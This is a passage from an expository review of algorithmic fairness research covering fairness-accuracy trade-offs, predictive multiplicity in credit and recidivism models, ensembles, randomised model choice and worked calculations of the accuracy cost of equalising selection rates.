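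Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, offer a conceptual critique and no experiment. They point to redlining, in which lenders denied loans in minority neighbourhoods and marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters. A model trained on those decisions would count as accurate when it repeated them. They also object to treating fairness and accuracy as rival goals in an optimisation problem, like a factory's choice between making cars and planes from the same steel. Researchers who do this speak of a "cost of fairness" but seldom of a "cost of accuracy," so only fairness has to be justified.

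The criticism of the wording is fair, but the mathematics doesn't require fairness and accuracy to always conflict. Menon and Williamson's curve has a flat stretch where fairness can increase without reducing accuracy. Their method can't detect a gain in true accuracy, because it treats the labels as correct and starts from the model that fits them best.

The importance of the biased-label reply depends on the label. A manager's rating or a past loan decision can carry the prejudice of the person who made it, while a missed payment is a recorded event, which leaves less room for this kind of bias. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that heavier policing could inflate arrest figures for black defendants, but consider the problem smaller for violent crime, where the racial distribution of arrests is in line with victims' reports. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show that a model trained on doctors'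 diagnoses of diabetes, without blood tests, underestimated risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The researchers would fix the label before forcing the model's selection rates to be equal.

The multiplicity argument is that several models match the recorded outcomes about equally well, and it does not depend on whether those outcomes are biased. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, says that multiplicity tempers the trade-off, while biased outcome measures make it collapse. "Collapse" is too strong where the labels are good or true base rates differ, but the distinction is useful in practice. Under the multiplicity argument, a firm can look for an alternative with its existing test data, whereas under the biased-label argument it might have to accept a *lower* score on those data, and would first want evidence that the labels are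 wrong.

### The best possible model and the model in use

If the labels are sound, the constrained-optimum argument and the multiplicity argument can both be right about the same bank. Suppose the bank uses a model that is 80% accurate with a 20-point gap. The most accurate model it could build is 81% accurate, also with a 20-point gap, and the most accurate model with a 10-point gap is 80.5% accurate. Switching to the 10-point model would halve the gap and raise accuracy by half a point, but that model is still half a point less accurate than the best one the bank could build.

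The Broward County study provides some evidence that models in use are less accurate than the best available. Its retrained model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the COMPAS scores. The improvement is small, and a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have a smaller disparity, but it took only a standard statistical method and a handful of features.

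Corbett-Davies and colleagues also explain how a poor model can create a disparity. In a hypothetical county, 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. An official sorts black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the same information about white defendants and scores them all at 20%. The scores are right on average and the cutoff is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only black defendants. Using the ignored information would make the predictions more accurate and could narrow the gap. The constrained-optimum argument applies to a model with no such improvements left, while Black, Koepke and colleagues write about firms that can still improve their models.

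## The case that the cost falls on individuals

Individual applicants can lose out even when overall accuracy and selection rates stay the same or improve. In the bank example, the alternative model closes the gap without reducing accuracy, but it rejects 48 people in group A whom the baseline approved. Each of them could ask why the bank uses this model when an equally accurate one would give them a loan. The 48 people in group B whom the baseline rejected could have asked the same about the baseline. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) note in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* that such a person may have grounds to question whether the decision was fair and objective.

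On this view, the existence of many near-optimal models is mainly a cause for concern, because a model's accuracy is a weak defence of its decision about one person if an equally accurate model would decide the opposite. This objection applies both to firms that choose models for accuracy alone and to firms that want a smaller gap between groups. People disagree about how many individuals are subject to such decisions, whether this wrongs them, and whether trying to reduce the gap increases their number.

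### How many people depend on the choice of model

Marx and colleagues proposed two measures. *Ambiguity* is the share of people about whom at least one model in the Rashomon set disagrees with the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose predictions could change if the firm replaced the baseline with a single other model from the set. For N people and a baseline model h₀,

ambiguity = (number of people i for whom some h in R(ε) has h(i) ≠ h₀(i)) / N,

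discrepancy = the maximum, over all h in R(ε), of (number of people i with h(i) ≠ h₀(i)) / N.

Ambiguity is never smaller than discrepancy, because it counts everyone whose prediction changes under any of the competing models, while discrepancy counts only those whose prediction changes under a single model. In the earlier example of four linear models and 100 people, any two models disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. But for each of the 100 people, at least one model disagrees with the baseline, so ambiguity is 100%.

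In 2020, Marx and colleagues calculated both measures for linear models on eight data sets about reoffending, which had between about 5,400 and 114,500 records. To measure ambiguity, for each person they searched for the most accurate linear model that reversed that person's prediction, then checked whether its error was within the tolerance. To measure discrepancy, they searched for the model within the tolerance that disagreed most with the baseline. With a one-point tolerance, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the COMPAS data on rearrest for any crime, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

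The 44% figure, called ambiguity, counts everyone whose prediction at least one near-optimal model would reverse, even if nearly all the others agree with the baseline. Switching to any single one of these models would change the predictions of at most 17% of people, a measure called discrepancy. Both figures depend on how thoroughly researchers search for disagreement. When Marx and colleagues used 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions instead of an exhaustive search, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. A firm that trains a few models and sees little disagreement therefore can't conclude that near-optimal models rarely disagree.

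Some groups are more exposed than others. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts the measure to models that estimate a risk instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. For rearrest, it reports an ambiguity of 98% for Hispanic, 49% for white and 39% for African-American defendants. This reverses the earlier study's order for white and African-American defendants, so which group is more exposed may depend on the outcome and the measure.

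Ambiguity also treats a person whom one model in a thousand would classify differently the same as a person about whom the models are evenly split. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, distinguish these cases with a measure called *self-consistency*. It is the probability that two models give a person the same prediction when one training procedure produces both from different samples of the data. If B₀ models out of B predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes," the estimate is

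1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

A person's self-consistency equals 1 if all the models agree on their prediction and about 0.5 if the models split evenly. Cooper and colleagues typically trained 101 models, each on a different resampling of the training data. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the people in the COMPAS test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of people it was close to 0.5, so their prediction was effectively a coin toss. The results were almost identical across racial groups. In Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

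Cooper and colleagues did not limit their comparison to models within a set tolerance. Their figures therefore show how unstable a training procedure is, and some of the disagreement may come from models that a firm would reject as less accurate.

### When an arbitrary decision wrongs someone

These numbers are evidence of a moral problem only if people have a claim to decisions that don't depend on an arbitrary choice of model. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that applicants for jobs and loans usually have no such claim. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary". An algorithm follows a rule, so its decisions aren't arbitrary in the sense of being unconstrained. They think the most plausible complaint is that a firm's selection method serves the firm's own goals badly. But a rejected borrower would have this complaint against a lender only if it owed her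 a duty to pursue its own profits efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think it does.

If this is right, people whose rejection depends on a choice between equally accurate models have an even weaker complaint, because the firm's method serves its goals as well as any available alternative.

Creel and Hellman allow for exceptions. An employer that announces selection criteria may owe it to applicants to follow them, because it made a promise or because people relied on the announcement. Rejecting someone for their race wrongs them, though not because the decision is arbitrary. In criminal justice, the interests at stake create a duty to be accurate. This last exception matters because many of the highest estimates of disagreement come from predictions of reoffending.

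Creel and Hellman also argue that arbitrariness becomes a serious problem when many firms make the same mistake about the same person. They note that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies used HireVue, an automated screening product. Even competing products may reject the same people if their developers trained them on similar data. A person can apply elsewhere if one employer rejects them for a bad reason, but they may lose access to much of the job market if many employers use the same model. Creel and Hellman say that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule doesn't have. Passing a standard group fairness test doesn't solve the problem, because a model can select men and women at equal rates while every firm that uses it rejects the same individuals.

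Their argument gives some support for choosing a model for its smaller gap. A firm that does so can give rejected applicants a reason for its choice, unlike a firm that left the choice to a random seed. But that reason may not single out one model. When Marx and colleagues used a fairness measure to break the tie between near-optimal models on the COMPAS data, 102 competing models were still within 1% of the best result on that measure. A firm would still have to choose among them, and different choices would affect different people.

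### Whether fairness methods make predictions less stable

A fairness requirement can increase disagreement among the most accurate models, even though it rules some models out. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model approves everyone whose score is above a cutoff. The most accurate cutoff is 0, which has a gap in error rates of 0.15. If a rule limits the gap to 0.10, that cutoff no longer qualifies, and two others tie for the highest accuracy. These two cutoffs disagree about everyone whose score falls between them.

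Long and colleagues then tested existing fairness methods on real data. They trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, applied a method to each, and compared how much the models disagreed before and after. They measured the gap between groups by averaging the differences in true positive and false positive rates. When predicting students' performance, the original models mostly agreed. After one method reduced the gap, the models agreed on roughly half of the students but split almost evenly on 20%.

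They found a similar pattern in 50,000 records from Brazil's college entrance exam. The fairness methods reduced the gap between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, the models' scores became more stable for half of the people and much less stable for the other half. A developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have considered the methods a clear success and missed the loss of stability.

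This is good evidence that some fairness methods have a hidden drawback, but it isn't inevitable. Another method in the Brazilian experiment produced models whose predictions matched for 90% of people. Instability also hardly depended on how far a method had reduced the gap, which suggests that the method caused it more than the smaller gap did. All these methods change how a model learns or what it predicts. A firm can instead train several ordinary models and pick the one with the smallest gap, which doesn't create any new disagreement.

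### Who gets a different decision

Dai and colleagues calculate how likely each person is to be affected. A person's *flip probability* is the share of models in the Rashomon set that reverse the Bayes-optimal prediction about them. In large data sets it approaches

q(w) = 1 / (1 + exp(Cw)),

where w = |2p − 1| is the loss from flipping that person's prediction. C is a number that depends on the data and gets smaller as the tolerance grows. Someone with a p of 0.5 has a flip probability of one half, the highest possible. If C is 10, the probability is 12% for someone with a p of 0.6 and less than 0.1% for someone with a p of 0.9.

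At a two-point tolerance, an average of 12% of predictions flip in German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, compared with 7% in Adult and 5% in Health, a set of about 184,000 patient records. These shares are much larger than the tolerance because flips close to the cutoff reduce accuracy so little. A larger tolerance also affects people further from the cutoff. In German Credit, people with a p below 0.4 or above 0.6 almost certainly keep their prediction at a low tolerance, but at a higher one, anyone with a p between 0.1 and 0.9 has a real chance of a flip.

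Those averages describe models that Dai and colleagues drew at random from the set. A model that removes the gap changes decisions for different people. In German Credit, the gap disappears at a tolerance of 0.4 points. The shares of people with flipped predictions at that tolerance are as follows.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Model drawn at random | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| Model that removes the selection-rate gap | 11.6% | 3.3% |

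The data include fewer women than men, so each changed decision shifts women's selection rate more. Women are also more often close to the cutoff. Dai and colleagues describe the result as a greater disparity in who receives arbitrary and inconsistent predictions.

However, the direction of the changes matters more than their number. To close the gap, the search approves women whom the original model rejected and rejects men whom it approved. The 11.6% of women whose predictions flip therefore get a loan, and the people who lose out are the 3.3% of men whose predictions flip.

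All these figures are for the largest possible Rashomon set, which includes lists of decisions that no ordinary training method would produce. Dai and colleagues caution that a firm's own search may affect different people.

### Near-optimal models that mostly agree

Singh and Castillo found much less disagreement in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a study of RisCanvi, which has helped staff in Catalan prisons assess the risk of reoffending since 2009. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build simple scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for each risk factor. They required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's score, and searched for models with smaller gaps in error rates. They tested the resulting 78 models, all within a one-point tolerance, on 1,881 people released in 2019.

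Two models drawn at random from the 78 agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. They agreed this often even though the points they gave to the same risk factor varied widely. They disagreed mostly about people close to the cutoff.

The agreement could have been far lower. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person, so average agreement is lowest when mistakes are spread as evenly as possible across people. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the study's ordinary scoring models, average agreement could be as low as 54%. Agreement in Catalonia was much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people.

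The results differ from those for COMPAS partly because disagreement was measured differently. For about 30% of people, at least one of the 78 models disagreed with the others, which is not far from the 44% that Marx and colleagues found. Marx and colleagues also searched for a model that would reverse each person's prediction, whereas Singh and Castillo counted disagreements only among the models they had collected, so a more thorough search could find more. Singh and Castillo also suggest that their additional requirements reduced disagreement by excluding many models. If so, requiring a smaller gap doesn't have to make predictions less stable, although Long and colleagues found that it did with some methods.

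For the remaining disagreements, Singh and Castillo propose a *lowest-risk policy*, which gives each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns. So if any model predicts that someone won't reoffend, the policy does too. For the 2019 releases, the table compares this policy with RisCanvi and with scoring systems that the researchers trained without trying to reduce disparities. A false positive is a wrong prediction that someone will reoffend. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy for people who reoffend and its accuracy for people who don't.

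| | RisCanvi | Ordinary scoring systems | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |

About 29% of the people in the test reoffended. Compared with the ordinary scoring systems, the policy would therefore wrongly label about 200 fewer people as likely to reoffend, but miss about 75 more who did. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the additional misses would reduce public safety, but defend the policy with the legal principle that a court should resolve doubt in the defendant's favour. Spanish law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour, so some doubt is part of the assessment. Prisoners also rarely see how a model scores them, so they would struggle to show that an equally good model would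 have given them a lower risk. The policy gives them the lower risk without an appeal.

Part of the policy's success may come from this particular setting. Most people don't reoffend, and the training data left out recently released people who hadn't reoffended, because their five-year observation period wasn't over. Models trained on such data are likely to overestimate risk, so almost any change that lowers scores would help. A single model with a higher cutoff might do nearly as well as the policy.

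Marx and colleagues similarly suggest that decision-makers consider giving the favourable outcome to people who receive conflicting predictions from the models. A lender could do this by approving more borderline applicants, but it would lose money on the extra defaults. An employer with ten vacancies can't hire everyone selected by at least one model.

### Combining models and declining to predict

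Another response is to combine many models into an *ensemble*, which averages their scores or takes a majority vote. The outcome then depends less on any one random seed. Long and colleagues prove that the chance that two such averages give a person clearly different scores falls exponentially as the number of models grows. In the Brazilian data, averaging 30 of the fairness-adjusted models made scores as stable as they had been before the adjustment, and the gap in error rates stayed small. But the researchers can't guarantee that the gap will always stay small, because an average of models that each meet a fairness requirement may not meet it.

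A majority vote also does little for someone when the models split almost evenly, since a vote of 51 to 50 could easily go the other way with a different set of models. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble decline to predict when self-consistency is below a chosen level, and leave those cases to some other process. On the Adult dataset, the models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of these people, whereas a typical single model was wrong about 17% of people overall.

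The drawback is that the ensemble often makes no prediction. With random forests and a minimum self-consistency of 0.75, it would make none for almost half of the people in the COMPAS test data. In the Adult data, it abstained more often for men. A second version, which combines models in two stages, abstained less often and more evenly but made more mistakes.

Cooper and colleagues also found that ensembles had small gaps in error rates between groups in nearly every task, even without any fairness method. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates was between 1.8 and 3 points. They conclude that many of the disparities in earlier research came from the instability of individual models, in which case one remedy could address both the instability and the disparities. This result covers error rates, not selection rates, and excludes everyone for whom the ensemble declined to predict.

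If people review the difficult cases, an organisation has to pay for their time and may still miss errors. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* reports that far fewer mistakes went unreviewed with ensembles than with a single model, while the number of cases sent to experts rose moderately. It also warns that small ensembles can disagree with each other, and that models can all agree on a wrong prediction.

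### Reconciling models and choosing at random

Developers can also correct models until they agree, instead of averaging them. If one model estimates that 70% of a group of applicants will repay and another estimates 40%, the estimates can't both be right, and data on similar past applicants can show which is worse. Haghighat and colleagues build on a theoretical method by Roth and others that uses this fact. They repeatedly find the two models that disagree most, check both against held-out outcomes, and move the worse model's predictions towards those outcomes and the average prediction of all the models. In their experiments, this often reduced disagreement almost to zero while accuracy stayed competitive.

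The method can't detect a bias that all the models share, because that bias doesn't make them disagree. Haghighat and colleagues add a separate step that compares each model with the outcomes of similar people, but a lender has few outcomes for the kinds of applicants it usually rejects. Borderline cases also remain difficult when the models agree on probabilities. If every model estimates someone's chance of repaying at 50%, the lender still has to approve or reject that person. Finally, models that agree about everyone have the same selection rates, so a firm that reconciles its models may lose the chance to choose one with a smaller gap between groups.

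Creel and Hellman recommend that a firm keep a set of sufficiently accurate models and draw one at random for each decision. Suppose half of the models in a set would reject a qualified applicant. If five employers all use the same model from this set, there is a 50% chance that all five reject her. If each employer draws its own model at random, the chance falls to about 3%. The employers lose little or no accuracy, and each decision is still based on a model's assessment of the applicant. Random choice also preserves group fairness better than averaging scores does. If every model in the set has a selection-rate gap below 5 points in the same population, the expected gap from drawing among them is also below 5 points.

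Random choice helps only people whom at least one of the models would approve. Singh and Castillo also note that people with a stake in a decision often view randomisation unfavourably. Randomisation is best suited to fields such as hiring, where a person can apply to many firms. A defendant usually faces only one court, so a random draw would not spread the risk over several decisions. Creel and Hellman themselves treat criminal justice as a field where people are owed accuracy.

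## How much accuracy equal selection rates cost in principle

In an invented population, unlike a real one, we know the true probabilities, so we can calculate in a few lines how much accuracy we lose by closing the gap in selection rates. Accuracy barely falls over the first part of the reduction and falls most over the last part.

### Two groups with known probabilities

Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants in groups A and B and knows each applicant's true probability p of repaying. In group A, p ranges evenly from 0.2 to 1.0, and in group B from 0 to 0.8, so the base rates are 60% and 40%. The Bayes-optimal model approves everyone with p above 0.5, which is 62.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B. Its approval rates differ by 25 percentage points, and its accuracy is 71.25%.

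To narrow the gap, the bank can raise the cutoff for group A and lower it for group B.

| Cutoffs, A and B | Selection rates, A and B | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 25 points | 71.25% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 56.25% and 43.75% | 12.5 points | 70.94% |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 50% and 50% | 0 points | 70% |

Closing the gap costs 1.25 points of accuracy, but halving it costs only 0.31 points, a quarter as much.

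The cost grows with the square of the reduction. If the bank moves each cutoff by t, the decision changes for t/0.8 = 1.25t of each group. One group's selection rate falls by that amount and the other's rises by it, so the gap shrinks by r = 2.5t. Reversing the decision about someone at a distance s from one half loses |2p − 1| = 2s correct predictions on average. The distances run evenly from 0 to t, so the average loss per flip is t. The total loss of accuracy is therefore

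1.25t × t = 1.25t² = 0.2r².

A larger reduction in the selection-rate gap needs more flips, and the extra flips each lower accuracy by more. In this example, the first 5 points of reduction lower accuracy by 0.05 points, and the last 5 lower it by 0.45.

A similar formula holds for other populations, as long as the bank moves the cutoffs only a little. Let π be a group's share of all applicants, and let f be the density of the group's members near p = 0.5 (1.25 for both groups in the example). The cheapest way to reduce the gap by r then costs about

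r² / (f_A/π_A + f_B/π_B).

To achieve this, the bank moves each group's cutoff by an amount inversely proportional to the group's size, so that the last flip in each group loses the same amount of accuracy per point of gap closed. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves that the most accurate rule for any permitted gap has this form, with the two cutoffs moving in opposite directions. It also proves that the accuracy loss is convex in the gap, whether the gap is in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates.

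The formula implies that closing a gap reduces overall accuracy less when one group is small, but the loss within that group can be much larger. If group B made up 10% of applicants, the best cutoffs for closing the gap would be 0.52 for group A and 0.32 for group B, and overall accuracy would fall by 0.45 points instead of 1.25. Accuracy would fall by about 4 points within group B and by 0.05 within group A.

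These rules use a different cutoff for each group, which the law may not allow. For a model that can't use group membership when it makes a prediction, Zeng and colleagues derive a rule of the same form as Menon and Williamson's.

The restriction can greatly increase the accuracy loss. Suppose the bank knows only p for each applicant. At every value between 0.2 and 0.8 there are equal numbers from both groups, so moving a common cutoff within that range changes both selection rates equally and leaves the gap at 25 points. The bank can infer group membership only for people above 0.8, who are all in group A, and people below 0.2, who are all in group B. Rejecting everyone between 0.8 and 0.9 and approving everyone between 0.1 and 0.2 closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Accuracy still falls to 62.5%, a loss seven times as large as with separate cutoffs. Even the first changed decision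 loses an expected 0.6 correct predictions. Real features usually contain some information about group membership that is unrelated to repayment, so the accuracy loss for a real bank would probably lie between these extremes.

### A limit that assumes known outcomes

Laufer and colleagues ask when a firm could match its baseline model's performance with no gap at all, if it could make any set of decisions it liked. They measure performance by the utility

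U(h) = TPR − λFPR,

where TPR and FPR are model h's true positive and false positive rates across all applicants, and λ is the weight the firm gives to false positives. Call the group with the higher base rate group 1. Their first theorem defines a threshold

U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with good and bad outcomes, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates. A model with no gap and at least the baseline's utility exists if and only if the baseline's utility is no higher than U*. (The theorem lets the firm randomise decisions, in case the numbers don't divide evenly.)

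The proof starts from a perfect model, whose gap equals the difference in base rates, and adds mistakes. Two kinds of mistake narrow the gap:

- Rejecting someone in group 1 with a good outcome lowers utility by 1/n₊ and the gap by 1/n₁, so it costs n₁/n₊ in utility per unit of gap.
- Selecting someone in group 2 with a bad outcome lowers utility by λ/n₋ and the gap by 1/n₂, so it costs λn₂/n₋ per unit of gap.

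The other mistakes lower utility and widen the gap. The firm should therefore make whichever of the two gap-narrowing mistakes loses less utility for the same reduction in the gap, until the gap is zero. Its remaining utility is then U*.

With 1,000 applicants from the uniform example, 300 of the 500 people in group A would repay and 200 of the 500 in group B. If λ is 1, both kinds of mistake count equally and U* is 0.8. The firm needs 100 mistakes to remove the perfect model's 20-point gap, so the threshold corresponds to 90% accuracy. A firm whose baseline is above the threshold can still narrow the gap. For example, a 95% accurate model makes 50 mistakes, and if all 50 narrow the gap, it falls to 10 points.

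Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, reach the same 90% accuracy limit by a different argument. A group's error rate can't be lower than the difference between its base rate and its selection rate. If groups with base rates of 60% and 40% have the same selection rate, their error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, whatever the selection rate is. With groups of equal size, the average error rate is at least 10%. Zhao and Gordon note that their bound gives both groups' error rates equal weight, so overall error can still be small when a minority's error rate is large.

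Both limits are loose because they allow decisions based on the outcomes themselves, while a bank has to decide before it knows who will repay. With the features in the uniform example, the bank's best model is only 71.25% accurate, far below the 90% threshold. Its best model with no gap is 70% accurate, and that is the limit that matters to the bank. If its baseline is 69% accurate, it can close the gap without losing accuracy, but if its baseline is 71% accurate, it can only narrow the gap to about 14 points at the same accuracy.

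Laufer and colleagues warn that alternatives with no gap aren't always available or easy to find. The theorem is useful mainly against the defence that different base rates alone make a firm's gap unavoidable. For the bank with 600 and 400 applicants in the first section, U* is 0.86 when λ is 1, while the baseline's utility is 0.58. To defend a gap, that bank would therefore need to point to the limits of its features rather than to the base rates.

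### Why the least discriminatory model is hard to find

A firm that knew every true probability could still struggle to find the model with the smallest gap. A model has to treat applicants with identical features the same way, so it selects or rejects each such type as a whole. Each type it selects adds a fixed amount to utility and a fixed amount, positive or negative, to the gap. The firm needs a set of types that together provide enough utility and whose effects on the gap come as close as possible to cancelling out.

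Laufer and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard by showing that a fast way of doing it would also solve the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the integers in a list add up to zero. They turn each integer in the list into a type of applicant, and the number of people of that type is twice the integer's absolute value. These people are in group 1 if the integer is positive and group 2 if it is negative. For example, the integers 5, −3, −2 and 7 become four types with 10 people in group 1, 6 in group 2, 4 in group 2 and 14 in group 1, all with good outcomes.

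The baseline model selects just one additional person, who is in group 1. The population also includes people with bad outcomes, who make the groups equal in size. No model could select them without losing too much utility. Because each integer's type has an even number of people, an alternative can beat the baseline's gap of one person only by selecting equal numbers from the two groups. For example, selecting the types for 5, −3 and −2 gives ten people from each group. An equal selection exists exactly when some of the integers add up to zero.

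The number of possible selections doubles with each type, so 40 types allow more than a trillion. But the proof depends on differences as small as one person. If the firm can accept a gap slightly above the smallest, it can round each type's effect on the gap, then go through the types one at a time, keeping only the highest-utility selection for each rounded gap it can reach. With 40 types and effects rounded to the nearest 0.005 points, this takes about 1.6 million steps and finds a gap within 0.2 points of the smallest.

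Laufer and colleagues state that finding a close approximation takes time proportional to at most the cube of the problem's size divided by the margin the firm allows. They omit the proof because it is similar to known methods for subset sum. They suggest one percentage point as an example of a difference that the law might consider trivial.

### Sorting people by the cost of a flip

Dai and colleagues get around the hardness result by allowing a model to change each person's prediction separately. No flip then affects a whole type of applicant at once. If group A has the higher selection rate, rejecting any approved person in it narrows the gap by one divided by the size of group A. Approving any rejected person in group B narrows it by one divided by the size of group B. All useful flips within a group are therefore equally valuable, and the firm should always start with the cheapest. The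 method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each person and calculate the loss from a flip, |2p − 1|.
2. List the approved people in group A and the rejected people in group B, and sort each list from the smallest loss to the largest.
3. Flip as many people from the first list as the tolerance allows, then use any tolerance left over on the second list.
4. Undo the flips from the first list one at a time, starting with the most expensive, and use the freed tolerance for more flips from the second. Keep the combination that reduces the gap most.

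Suppose group A has 100 people and group B has 50, so a flip in A narrows the gap by 1 point and a flip in B by 2 points. The cheapest flips in A lose 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14 correct predictions, and the cheapest in B lose 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20. If the tolerance allows a total loss of 0.30, the method compares these combinations:

| Flips in A | Flips in B | Total loss | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
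| 3 | 1 | 0.22 | 5 points |
| 2 | 2 | 0.24 | 6 points |
| 1 | 2 | 0.18 | 5 points |
| 0 | 2 | 0.16 | 4 points |

The second combination is best. Sorting takes most of the computing time, which grows only slightly faster than the number of people, so the method can handle a dataset as large as Health. For gaps in true positive or false positive rates, some flips within a group reduce the gap more than others, so Dai and colleagues rank people by the reduction in the gap per unit of accuracy lost. This gives a result very close to the best possible.

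Eliminating the selection-rate gap lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point in German Credit and Health, and by slightly more than 2 points in Adult.

### What a random draw achieves

A firm that chose a model from the Rashomon set without looking at the gap could expect a much larger gap than the fairest model's. To study typical models, Dai and colleagues drew models at random from the largest possible set. They started from the Bayes-optimal predictions and went through the people repeatedly in random order, setting each prediction by coin toss whenever the tolerance allowed a flip. This gave 950 models for each dataset and tolerance. Their average gap was far larger than that of the fairest model at the same tolerance.

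In the uniform example with a tolerance of 1.25 points, the flip-probability formula from Dai and colleagues implies that a random model reverses about 10% of decisions and leaves a gap of 24.9 points. The rule with cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.4 loses the same accuracy and reverses 12.5% of decisions, but has no gap. The random model leaves a gap because it turns rejections into approvals about as often as the reverse in each group, so the changes cancel out.

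The random model also gives up nearly all the accuracy that the tolerance allows. Dai and colleagues prove that, in a large dataset, the average accuracy of models in the set approaches the Bayes-optimal accuracy minus ε. Larger losses allow far more combinations of flips, so most models in the set lose close to ε. A firm that widens its tolerance and then picks a model at random may therefore lose accuracy and gain almost nothing in return.

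Drawing several models and keeping the fairest can narrow the gap in selection rates, depending on the data. In German Credit, with a tolerance of 2 points, the fairest of 40 random draws would typically have a gap 46% smaller than the Bayes-optimal model's. In Health, drawing from the whole set did little to narrow the gap. One likely reason is that German Credit has only 1,000 records, so chance can shift its selection rates noticeably, while in Health the random flips average out over many more people.

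Models that a firm trains can behave differently from random lists of decisions. In Health, sampling only logistic regressions reduced the gap more than sampling from the whole set. The logistic regressions also used much less of the tolerance, on average about 40% in German Credit, 15% in Adult and 2% in Health. Hays and colleagues find that retrained models often vary considerably more in their gaps than in their accuracy. The poor results of random draws are therefore a reason to measure the gap, but they don't show that retraining can't reduce it.

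### Estimated probabilities and unrestricted models

Dai and colleagues calculate both accuracy and the gap from estimated probabilities rather than recorded outcomes. This prevents a model from looking good just because it matches chance events in the data, but it makes the results depend on the estimates. Suppose the estimates give a set of applicants in group A a 52% chance of repaying, when 60% of them would repay. Each rejection then loses 0.20 correct predictions on average, five times the estimated loss of 0.04. Dai and colleagues repeated the analysis with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and found no notable differences from their logistic regressions. This is somewhat reassuring, but both methods used the same features and could share the same errors.

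The estimates also depend on the features in the dataset. With better features, a model could separate people now rated near 50% into likely and unlikely repayers. That model would be more accurate, but fewer of its decisions could be flipped with little loss of accuracy. The half-point loss in German Credit is therefore relative to a good model using that dataset's features, and a lender with richer data might lose more accuracy by equalizing selection rates.

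Although the calculation allows lists of decisions that ordinary training could never produce, the list with the smallest gap has a simple structure. It flips the decisions for the people in each group whose estimated probabilities are closest to one half, which amounts to setting one cutoff for group A and another for group B. A firm could apply the same cutoffs to new applicants. The main obstacle is that it would need to use each applicant's group membership, and the uniform example shows how much more accuracy it can lose without that information.

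### What raises the cost

Equalizing selection rates loses more accuracy when few people are near the cutoff. In the uniform example, closing the 25-point gap reverses 12.5% of decisions and lowers accuracy by 1.25 points. If nobody's p were within 0.2 of one half, each reversal would lose at least 0.4 correct predictions on average, so closing a gap of that size would lower accuracy by at least 5 points. Even the first reversals, which lose almost no accuracy in the uniform example, would each lose at least 0.4 correct predictions.

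Very accurate models tend to have this problem, because their accuracy comes from people whose outcomes are easy to predict. The Bayes-optimal model's expected accuracy is one half plus half the average of |2p − 1|. Dai and colleagues report averages of 0.50 for German Credit and 0.74 for Health, which correspond to accuracies of 75% and 87%. A perfect model has no uncertain cases. For two equal-sized groups with base rates of 60% and 40%, equalizing its selection rates lowers accuracy by 10 points, eight times the drop in the uniform example with the same base rates.

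The accuracy lost by equalizing selection rates can depend more on the size of the original gap, the sizes of the groups and the number of borderline people in each than on average certainty. Health has the highest average certainty of the three datasets, yet closing its gap lowers accuracy by less than half a point, compared with over 2 points for Adult.

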